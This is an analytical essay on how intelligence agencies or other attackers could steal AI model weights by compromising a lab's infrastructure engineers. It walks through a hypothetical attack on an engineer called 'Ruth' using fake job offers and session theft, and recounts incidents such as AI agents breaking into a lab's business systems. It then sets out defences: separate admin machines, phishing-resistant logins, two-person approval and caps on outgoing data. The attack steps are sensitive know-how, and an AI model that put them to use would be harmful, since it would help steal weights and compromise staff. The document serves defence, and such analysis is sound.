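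Automated accounts matter because labs now use AI agents for much of their engineering. Recruiters can't approach agents on LinkedIn as they can engineers, but an intruder on an engineer's laptop may be able to direct every agent the engineer runs. Anthropic has acknowledged that its traditional access controls were not built for agents at the scale it now uses them.

### The leaked steps applied to one engineer

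Suppose an engineer called Ruth keeps a training cluster running for an American lab. The NSA specialist would have started with the lab's routers and used them to identify an administrator. This would probably fail, because Ruth manages rented computers over an encrypted connection and never sends a readable router configuration across the internet. A tapped cable might show that somebody at her home connects to the lab's gateway every day, but the lab's lawyers do too, so this wouldn't identify her as an engineer.

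An attacker today can start with Ruth's name. Her professional profile gives her employer and mentions large clusters. Labs' papers can be more specific. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits named staff under headings such as "Compute cluster scaling" and "Distributed training infrastructure". These credits are close to the specialist's master list for one company, although people have since changed jobs. If Ruth also fixes bugs in public code, her commits suggest which systems she knows.

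Finding her private accounts is harder in one way, because websites now encrypt the cookies that GCHQ used to match. But an attacker can often make the same connection using old commits, leaked customer databases or language models, as the tests on Hacker News users showed, and none of these methods requires tapping a cable.

An agency that relied on QUANTUM INSERT would now find it harder to get malware onto her computer. LinkedIn's encryption would defeat that attack, so the agency would probably have to send her something instead. A fake job offer is an obvious choice, since engineers with her skills receive plenty of real ones.

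If the offer led to a fake login page, a hardware login key would protect her, because this small device proves who she is only to the real website. It would not stop her from running a malicious coding test, and it wouldn't help once malware had copied her logged-in session, as happened at LayerZero Labs.

The harm would then depend largely on which computer she used. Some labs may allow only laptops they manage to connect. At such a lab, if she ran the test on her own machine, the attacker would get her private files and messages but no direct way into the cluster. On a work laptop, the lab might block the program. The update log of Anthropic's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists a plan from October 2024 to let only approved software run on employees' computers. Such a rule is hard to apply strictly to engineers, who build and run new programs all day.

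Even if the attacker gets control of Ruth's work laptop, she may have no standing access to the weights. Under Anthropic's 2024 plans, an employee would need a reason, a colleague's approval and a hardware key to get temporary access. The attacker could wait until Ruth had a real reason to ask, then misuse the session she opened. GCHQ showed that much patience at Belgacom.

The attacker could also read Ruth's messages to find out which colleagues have the access she lacks. GCHQ did similar research once it was inside Belgacom. A file from Ruth's account would look much less suspicious to those colleagues than one from a stranger.

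A smaller group than GCHQ's Belgacom team could now do much of the research, though it still couldn't tap the cable. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says that AI lets attackers work faster, pursue more targets and use fewer resources.

Protecting only administrators would be a mistake. At Gemalto, GCHQ's analysts were more interested in a sales manager than in a possible administrator. A researcher with no special rights may have unpublished training methods on a laptop, which are much smaller than the model weights and easier to send out unnoticed.

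### Known attempts on AI companies and their staff

The closest public parallel to the leaked method is an attempt to hack OpenAI's employees. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (October 2024) describes how a hacking group, probably based in China, sent malicious emails to employees' work and personal addresses. OpenAI learned of the emails from a tip that May. The hackers posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the file inside would have seen a list of error messages while malware took control of the computer.

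OpenAI's security team found that the emails never reached the work addresses. The company also wrote that it had blocked them before they reached employees' inboxes, but it doesn't run its employees' private email, so this can hardly cover the personal addresses. It reported no infection, and it didn't explain what happened to the emails sent to personal addresses or say what jobs the employees held. A request for help with ChatGPT could be meant for almost anyone at the company, so the case doesn't show that the group was looking for administrators.

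OpenAI also found ChatGPT accounts that used the group's servers. The people using these accounts had asked for help finding software flaws and for variations on a job recruitment message. The group was apparently interested in the fake recruiter approach too, although OpenAI did not report that anyone had used it on OpenAI staff.

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at the companies that label its data had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous questions about biology.

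The contractors did not reach the weights, customers' data or the company's core networks. Anthropic was able to contain the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it because the contractors only had access to a model, which a lab can revoke. It could not have done so if they had stolen a copy of the weights. But two weeks with an unfiltered model might be enough for some attackers.

The broadest intrusion came in October. Cathedral, a security startup whose founders had worked for Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that they used flaws in other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. The agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced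 models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, but said Cathedral had not reached weights, source code or customers' conversations. The company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had minimized its access to data.

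Tangermann (2026) reported in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Anthropic told the Washington Post that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's software. If that is right, the 12 hours probably don't include the failed attempts. It would also mean Anthropic's own systems were hard to enter directly and its suppliers' software was easier. The same reasoning led the NSA specialist to target administrators.

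Nothing that Cathedral reportedly reached would let anyone run a copy of Claude. But personnel and IT systems would be very useful to an attacker looking for someone like Ruth, because they typically show each person's team and rights. GCHQ had to piece that together from cookies and LinkedIn. Neither article reports that Cathedral's agents searched for infrastructure staff.

An unnamed Trump official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. That seems too optimistic, because Chinese hackers had been inside phone companies' routers since at least 2021. Anthropic also reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations.

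Earlier in October the authorities had arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI. TechSpot reported that the suspect was an OpenAI engineer and that the company saw no sign of access to model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the engineer acted deliberately, whereas the leaked method works on people who don't know they are being used.

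### What the labs promise about states and insiders

Labs often measure security on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. Each level describes the attackers that a lab at that level should usually be able to stop.

| RAND level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
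| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable institutions, mainly state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those institutions |

The Belgacom operation probably belongs between the last two. GCHQ assembled a special team for it, but the centre that ran it also ran other operations the same way.

Anthropic has a separate standard, ASL-3, which is easy to confuse with SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company introduced ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4. In its policy at the time, Anthropic promised to assess whether its defences were strong enough against non-state attackers, and against state hackers only if they used broad, untargeted techniques.

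The same policy narrowed the promise about insiders. Until 14 May 2025, it explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. From then on, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic used "sophisticated" for insiders who had continuing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access, whatever their skill. Ruth's job would have put her in this group. On a broad reading, the group would also have included cloud provider employees who can access the machines.

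Anthropic therefore did not claim that its ASL-3 defences would stop an operation like the one against Belgacom, though they might have held. An agency that singled out Ruth would have been using targeted techniques, whether it recruited her or hacked her laptop without her knowledge.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. The policy says Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its own ASL-3 protections. Separately, it recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research, or can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons.

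For models that can automate research, the recommendations call for protection against thieves backed by "top-tier states" and against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive and the "most privileged technical employees". This matches the leaked method far better than ASL-3 did. But Anthropic writes that it can't commit to the recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused to meet them, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

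That is a reasonable argument about pausing but a weaker one about security, because a lab's defences protect its weights even if its competitors have none. But strict security slows research, and a lab that accepted the full slowdown alone could fall behind. Theft from a less secure competitor could also leave the world in much the same danger.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. By January 2027 it wants central records of all its critical AI development, with AI searching them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. Both are goals, not firm commitments. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate large parts of research as soon as early 2027, so it may need SL4 before it has finished the list.

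The company has also experimented with isolated networks, which an engineer couldn't reach from an ordinary laptop. In May 2026 it doubted they were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype to find out how much isolation would slow people down, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had prioritized other work over the matching physical security.

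Google DeepMind also used RAND's scale in the 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which recommended about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set a "High" security standard without tying it to RAND's levels. OpenAI had not yet written a standard for its top category, "Critical", and promised to halt development of any model that reached that category until the standard was written.

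### Whether a friendly government would do it

The NSA targeted administrators partly because it couldn't simply ask a foreign phone company for help, as it can with an American lab. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, after the companies told the government about weaknesses they had found. The companies did not announce a pause, but they restricted access to the findings.

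The US government can also pressure AI labs. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* notes that the government tried to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to change its contract with the Pentagon. That label can shut a supplier out of defence work. American courts can also order a company, sometimes in secret, to hand over customers' data.

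These open routes are a good reason to doubt that the NSA would hack an American lab's staff in the United States. A lab that cooperates can explain how its models work and keep supplying new ones, while stolen weights soon go out of date. If the lab discovered an intrusion, the government could lose that cooperation and face a scandal. US law also protects Americans far better than it protects foreigners.

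But the NSA has sometimes taken a company's data secretly even when it had a legal route to it. In October 2013 The Washington Post reported from the Snowden files that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data from the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. The NSA already had a court-approved programme, PRISM, for obtaining data from both companies. A lab that receives an open request also learns what the government wants and may refuse, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

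Foreign labs have much less reason to feel safe. Britain and Belgium were NATO allies and fellow members of the European Union when GCHQ broke into Belgacom. If an American or British agency wanted to know how far a French or Chinese lab had got, it would have no comparable way to compel an answer, and the lab's engineers would be in much the same position as Belgacom's were.

An American lab's employees abroad have uneven legal protection from the NSA. The agency can target a foreign engineer in Zurich without a judge's approval, but it needs a court order to target an American at the next desk. If it really wanted the lab's data, it might have trouble arguing that the foreign engineer was the true target, because the legal protections for Americans also cover American companies. These restrictions don't apply to other governments.

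A lab might leave friendly agencies out of its plans because defences that would stop the NSA are extremely expensive and labs benefit from the agency's warnings about other countries' hackers. Anthropic recommends that labs prepare for the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime for the industry. An ally's spy agency could therefore count as a threat today and stop counting as one if its country joined such a regime.

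The case for including them seems stronger, mainly because a lab can't build a login system that only friendly spies can defeat. If GCHQ can get into Ruth's account, others probably can too. A lab that receives an open request can also consult its lawyers, limit what it hands over and keep a record, but it can't do any of this about an intrusion it hasn't noticed. An agency that copies the weights also has to protect them. The NSA failed to protect some of its own hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published, and in 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to spread around the world.

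## Protecting infrastructure staff and limiting what one person can open

To steal a model through Ruth, an attacker has to find her, infect a computer she uses or steal her login, get from there to the cluster, and send the weights out. Her lab can interfere at every step. Much of the best public advice on protecting administrators comes from agencies that appear in the leaked files: the NSA, its Canadian and Australian partners, and GCHQ, through its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Their advice seems to rest mainly on break-ins they have investigated, so it is better evidence of how intruders work than of how much any single measure helps.

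### Publishing less about who runs what

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, the benefits ministry, forbids its administrators from sharing details of their roles online. Its *Security Standard* (2026) applies this rule to everyone with "privileged" rights, such as the right to change security settings, manage other people's accounts, or modify an AI system's training data or weights. The ministry is stricter on this than OpenAI was in 2023, when it credited engineers by name for work on its computing cluster.

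Keeping quiet about which engineers run a lab's cluster makes the search harder for attackers who start from job titles, as GCHQ did at Mach and Sandworm did on job sites. Such attackers then have to approach more people, any of whom might report them.

But Ruth can't withdraw her old commits, her name on papers or any leaked customer records, and a language model may be able to work out her job from them. A complete ban would also hurt her, because engineers find jobs partly through a visible record of their work. A lab could reasonably let her name her employer and general job title, and ask her to leave out the systems she runs. It could also list a paper's contributors without team headings.

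### A separate computer for administration

GCHQ got into Belgacom because engineers visited LinkedIn from computers on the company's network. The standard remedy is to give each administrator a second computer. Microsoft's *Use privileged access workstations* describes this computer as locked down so that it can run only the necessary administrative tools.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of Australia's signals intelligence agency, recommends using a physically separate machine for administrative work, with no web or email access. The machine should connect only to the systems it manages, preferably through a "jump box", a hardened server that administrative sessions pass through. The centre calls administrators' rights the "keys to the kingdom", as the NSA specialist did. Intruders had obtained extensive administrative rights in most of the Australian government break-ins the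 agency has handled.

With this arrangement, an attacker who infected Ruth's everyday laptop could read her mail and messages but would have no direct way into the cluster. QUANTUM INSERT wouldn't work on the second computer, because she never visits ordinary websites with it. The NCSC's *Introduction to identity and access management* calls this principle "browse down", meaning that administrators should control a less trusted system from a more trusted one, never the reverse. The NCSC advises companies to assume that an attacker already controls a device unless they are confident about how it has been secured.

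Some companies save money by running the administrative computer as a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the everyday laptop. The Australian centre ranks this below the other arrangements it considers, because malware on the laptop can record what Ruth types into the virtual machine. It is safer to do administrative work on the laptop itself and everyday web browsing in the virtual machine.

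Ruth manages rented computers over the internet, so her second machine can't be completely offline. The Australian guidance allows an exception for a jump box that can reach only the cloud provider and essential services such as updates. The lab can also set its cloud systems to accept administrator logins only from the lab's own addresses, a restriction much like the one in the Kenyan router's access list.

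After the Chinese intrusions, the NSA and its partners gave phone companies similar advice in *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure* (2024), published by CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The guidance recommends using dedicated administrative computers on a physically separate network, turning off telnet, and not sending router configurations by FTP or unencrypted email. DISCOROUTE would have collected very little from a network that followed this advice.

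Separate computers don't suit researchers, who need the web and run new programs all day. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* lets general developers run any application and visit any website, as long as the laptop has security software. At LayerZero Labs, the security software missed the malware, so a lab also needs to limit what researchers' accounts can reach.

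The British ministry sorts administrators into the NCSC's four tiers and, by default, requires dedicated computers only for the top two, where a stolen account would do the most damage. Tier 0 accounts can create other powerful accounts, while Tier 3 includes helpdesk staff who reset passwords. The ministry also requires technical controls that stop lower-tier accounts from resetting the logins of higher-tier ones. At a lab, this would stop an attacker from using a helpdesk worker's stolen account to reach the weights. The lab's identity engineers would still be in Tier 0, so their accounts need the most protection.

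It is best to set up these computers before an attack. The Australian centre warns that companies often have to build them during a break-in, which gives the intruder more time. CISA's *Configure Tactical Privileged Access Workstation* adds that software on a hastily prepared machine may break, or its security settings may get in the responders' way.

### Logins that a fake site can't steal

One-time codes don't protect against a fake login page, because the victim types the code into the fake page too. Thieves took over a developer's npm account this way in September 2025. CISA's *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) says that app codes can still be phished and that only logins built on the FIDO standard, which hardware login keys use, resist phishing.

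CISA prefers hardware keys but also accepts passkeys, which can keep the same kind of secret on a phone or computer. Once people have switched, they should turn off weaker methods, especially text-message codes, because an attacker can use the weakest method that still works.

FIDO doesn't protect a session stolen after login, as the thefts at Safe{Wallet} and LayerZero Labs showed. CISA and its partners advise companies to limit how long sessions last, and the UK Cabinet Office sets a maximum of 12 hours for privileged sessions. A 12-hour limit would have forced LayerZero's hackers to keep stealing new sessions, but it's plenty of time to copy a model from a data centre with a fast connection. Checking the device at every request, as LayerZero Labs now does, also helps.

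An attacker can also get round a hardware key by persuading someone to replace it, and one phone call could be enough. The Department for Work and Pensions cites threat assessments that found attackers notably more intent on compromising support staff through deception. When someone requests an administrative action by phone, message or video call, the department's staff must confirm it through a second channel that they can verify cryptographically. The department doesn't consider a familiar voice or face sufficient, because AI can fake both.

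### Help with private accounts and home equipment

The LastPass intruder recorded an engineer's master password on a home computer. A lab has no authority over its employees' home computers, but it can make them less useful to an attacker by letting only lab-managed devices connect to its systems. An attacker could still use Ruth's private mailbox to impersonate her, learn about her colleagues or find out when she is travelling.

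CISA's mobile guidance is a good starting point for securing private accounts. CISA wrote it mainly for senior officials and politicians whom Chinese hackers might single out, but an engineer with access to model weights could attract the same hackers. It recommends:

- FIDO logins for private email and social media, and Google's Advanced Protection programme for Gmail users
- a password manager with a long, unique main password
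- a PIN on the mobile phone account, so that a thief can't easily transfer the number to another phone
- automatic updates and a recent phone
- Lockdown Mode on iPhones, which restricts features that attackers could exploit

CISA advises against personal VPNs, because they mostly shift the risk from the internet provider to the VPN company.

CISA acknowledges that no single measure removes all the risk. The National Law Review describes a later CISA alert about attackers who used "zero-click" exploits, which infect a phone without its owner doing anything. The attackers also used QR codes that linked a victim's messaging account to a device they controlled.

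A lab can pay for the keys, a new phone and a better home router, and offer an expert to set them up. It shouldn't ask for private passwords or install monitoring software on personal devices. Both are intrusive, and a company system that could read every engineer's private mail would be an excellent target for a spy.

### Access for one task at a time

A lab should also limit what an attacker can do with Ruth's account. If she has no standing access, she has to request the rights she needs, and they expire automatically after a set time. The British ministry requires this wherever it is technically feasible. Its managers also review every privileged account at least every 90 days, and it suspends accounts unused for four weeks.

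If Ruth needs the weights for three two-hour tasks a month, her account can open them for only six hours out of about 730. An intruder who had her account for one random hour would have less than a 1% chance of being able to open the weights, but one who stayed for a month would almost certainly be able to at some point. Temporary access therefore works best when the lab can detect intruders fairly quickly.

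Access requests can help detect intruders. The NCSC suggests that administrators might be able to log in to a server only after another team has filed a repair ticket. An intruder would then also need to forge a ticket or wait for a real one. The NCSC also suggests sending an alert when an administrator opens a critical server, and having someone confirm that the administrator meant to open it.

AI agents need the same limits. The ministry requires every agent to have its own ID and a named user, and to leave a full log. Investigators could then tell Ruth's commands from those of her agents, though an intruder on her laptop might still be able to control both.

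A lab also needs emergency accounts in case the approval system fails. These "break-glass" accounts bypass the usual controls, which makes them valuable to an intruder. For the equivalent accounts on routers, CISA and its partners advise companies to change the password after each use and check that someone authorised that use.

### Approval by a second person

Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its weights. This should stop an intruder who controls only Ruth's account, as well as Ruth herself if she decides to steal the weights. In one method from the British ministry's standard, one administrator unlocks a critical operation and a different one carries it out.

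The second person adds little protection if they approve everything, or if they see only what the first person's infected computer shows them. At Bybit, several employees approved the transfer that led to the theft because they all relied on the same altered web page. An approver should check the request on their own device, against information from a separate system.

Schneier warns in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person control can double personnel costs. A lab can spend much less by requiring it only for the most dangerous actions, such as copying weights, changing the login system, turning off logs or raising the limit on outgoing data.

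### Limits on how fast weights can leave

The last defence is a cap on how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no thief can have stolen more than that. The cap works the same way whether the thief hacked Ruth, bribed her or found a flaw nobody knew about.

A cap of 10 megabits a second would increase the time needed to steal a two-terabyte model from half an hour to more than 18 days. The lab has to allow for compression, because a thief may accept a smaller, less accurate copy. A copy one-eighth the size would take a little over two days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still ranks strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

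How much a limit must slow a theft depends on how quickly the lab would notice it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a limit would clearly be inadequate if a thief could still take the weights in 10 hours.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), proposed guidance for the highest level on RAND's scale, calls for hardware to enforce the cap. A hardware cap would hold even if the lab's monitoring missed the theft. This matters for the leaked method because an attacker who opened the weights with a cluster administrator's stolen account might be able to use the same account to change a software limit.

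The standard assumes that the model is much larger than the data that legitimately needs to leave. This is probably true of a training cluster, but it may not be true of a popular chatbot. If 500 million people each received 1,000 words a day, at six bytes a word, the chatbot would send out three terabytes a day, or one and a half copies of the model. A cap on outgoing data that was high enough to serve those users would be too high to prevent theft of the model.

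A lab has several ways to reduce the problem:

- **Compression.** Text compresses very well and weights generally don't, so the lab can compress its answers and lower the cap.
- **A weaker model at the door.** *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable model could send out only short answers to questions from a less capable one, which would write the full reply to the customer.
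- **Matching replies to requests.** *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that nothing leave the server unless it answers a message that came in. A thief would then have to hide the weights in apparently normal replies, which the lab can check.

Anthropic called its bandwidth limits "preliminary" when it introduced them in May 2025. Even perfect limits wouldn't protect small secrets, such as training methods or one official's conversations. They also wouldn't stop an intruder from sabotaging a model or using it inside the lab. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that someone could partly recreate a model by asking it enough questions through its public interface, so this kind of theft wouldn't require an administrator.

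### How much it helps to have fewer administrators

Invented numbers can help illustrate the value of having fewer administrators and requiring two approvals. Suppose each administrator has a 1% chance per year of an attacker taking over their account, and that one takeover doesn't affect the chance of another.

If each administrator independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that all 200 escape is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so an attacker has an 87% chance of getting at least one. With 20 administrators, the attacker's chance is 18%. If the attacker needs two, the chances fall to 60% and 1.7%. The two-person rule therefore cuts the attacker's chances by about 90% at a company with 20 administrators, but by only about a third at one with 200.

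These figures depend on the takeovers being independent, and in practice they wouldn't be. All the administrators may use the same laptop protection, login system or VPN program, and an attacker who compromises one of these can reach every administrator. The third row below adds a 2% yearly chance of such a compromise.

One attacker may also target many people at once. After taking over one account, they can write to the others as a trusted colleague. The last row leaves out the shared tool and instead assumes that an attacker with exactly one account has a 20% chance of using it to get a second.

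| Yearly chance of a takeover (invented example) | 200 administrators | 20 administrators |
|---|---|---|
| At least one account | 87% | 18% |
| At least two, independently | 60% | 1.7% |
| At least two, with a shared tool at risk | 60% | 3.7% |
| At least two, when the first can lead to a second | 65% | 5.0% |

For the group of 20, the shared tool more than doubles the risk. Cutting the group to five would reduce the risk of losing two accounts independently from 1.7% to 0.1%, but the shared tool would keep the total at about 2.1%. At that size, the lab would gain more from giving the approvers a different login system than from removing more administrators.

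Each person's 1% risk may also rise as the group shrinks. An attacker who had been pursuing 200 people could put ten times as much effort into each of 20. In the worst case, each person's risk would rise to 10%, and the chance of at least one takeover would be 88%, about the same as before the cut. A lab that reduces the number of administrators should therefore spend some of the savings on protecting those who remain.

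The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts any two takeovers in the same year. The lab might discover the first before the second happened, or the two people might not be authorized to approve each other's requests.

### What the NSA did about its own administrators

Snowden had been a system administrator, which gave the NSA a reason to want fewer of them. On 8 August 2013 its director, Keith Alexander, announced that the agency was cutting its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90%, according to a Reuters story in Equipo Nizkor's *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access* (2013). Alexander said that automating their work would make the networks faster and more secure. The agency said it had started these efforts before the leaks and accelerated them afterwards. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the cuts would take several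 years.

Alexander also described a two-man rule, in remarks Schneier quotes in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*. An administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and entering a locked server room would take two people. Alexander expected the change to take time because it had to be made at some 15,000 sites.

Congress later ordered an audit. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA had begun after the leaks. The agency had told Congress in June 2015 that 34 of the 40 were complete, but after visiting four sites, the auditors concluded that it still had more to do.

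| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| A new system that gives administrators different levels of rights | Effective |
| Counting administrators and removing rights from people who didn't need them | Effective |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial, with unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partial, because it did not cover all high-risk users |
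| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective, and the number rose |
| Fewer people allowed to move data with removable media | Not effective, and the number rose |

The agency had recorded the reduction in privileged users as complete in July 2013. But it no longer had the spreadsheet that listed the original users, so it couldn't show how many there had been. Motherboard pointed out that the auditors did not explain how the spreadsheet had disappeared. Officials removed the rights of some users and invited them to apply again by email. The number of privileged users then rose steadily as people regained their rights.

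Nobody outside the government can tell whether the 90% cut happened, because the published audit has the numbers blacked out and covers everyone with privileged access, whatever their job title. The NSA could have cut many administrators' jobs while giving privileged access to other staff. But the cut was meant to reduce the number of people with access to secret information, and the rise in privileged users suggests that the agency largely failed to do that.

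In its reply to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the NSA called its progress a "good news story". It said that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that no measure could eliminate the insider threat. The auditors accepted both points but thought the agency should have had a plan and a way to measure success. Their criticism seems fair, since the NSA had two years after the leaks to count its privileged users properly.

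The NSA also took longer to implement the two-person rule than Alexander's announcement suggested. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that the agency's inspector general found the rule was still not properly implemented in data centres and equipment rooms. Defense One (2019) reported the same problem.

An AI lab has newer systems and far fewer sites, so it should find these changes easier. But it could make the same mistake of assuming it has finished reducing access because it has carried out a project to do so. A lab that announces a cut in standing access should be able to show an outside auditor how many accounts had that access before and after the cut, including automated accounts.

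### What the measures cost the staff

Engineers may reasonably object that their employer has no business in their private accounts. A lab can avoid most of this problem by ensuring that personal devices can't be used to reach its systems and by monitoring only work computers. Help with private accounts should be optional, and an outside firm could provide it without telling the lab what it finds. Restrictions on what staff post about their jobs do affect their private lives, so they should be narrow.

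These controls can slow work. The NCSC admits that separate computers and similar controls can be hard to use and unpopular with administrators. Schneier says that limiting employees to the information they need can hamper a company whose needs keep changing. Hardware keys add only a few seconds to a login, and most staff would notice a data cap only if they tried to move something very large. Temporary access and second approvals cause more delay. A lab can approve routine, low-risk requests automatically and reserve human approval for the weights and the login system. If the process is too slow, people will look for ways round it, and the lab will still be at risk despite the delay.

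**Foreign-born staff.** Many engineers at American labs come from other countries. Vetting them more strictly or keeping them away from sensitive work for fear of spies would be unfair to most of them and would lose the lab good people. It also would not address the leaked method, which works on people who have done nothing wrong. Vetting has limits even against deliberate insiders. Snowden and John Walker were both Americans with security clearances. Walker, whom Schneier recalls as an earlier case, was a US Navy officer who sold encryption secrets to the Soviet Union.

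Some foreign-born employees face a particular danger because the government of their birth country can threaten relatives who still live there. A lab should give them a confidential way to report such pressure without fear of losing their jobs. Second approvals and data caps for all staff, whatever their nationality, also help. If an employee can't take the weights alone, there is less reason to threaten that person's family.

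Cutting the number of administrators from 200 to 20 gives those 20 more control over AI systems that may become extremely powerful. They could misuse that control, or a chief executive could pressure them to misuse it. Requiring two people to approve an action is weak protection if both depend on the same boss for their jobs. The lab could require the second approval to come from a separate security team and keep the logs where neither the administrators nor the chief executive can erase them.

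A lab could also narrow each person's access rights and make smaller cuts to the number of people who have access. Giving 200 engineers narrow, temporary rights avoids creating a small group that controls everything. But if any of them can approve a request for the model weights, an attacker has 200 accounts to try. A reasonable compromise is to let many people do routine work and name a small group of approvers, drawn from different teams, for each critical system. A hardware cap on outgoing data avoids this tradeoff because it limits everyone equally, including the approvers and the chief executive.
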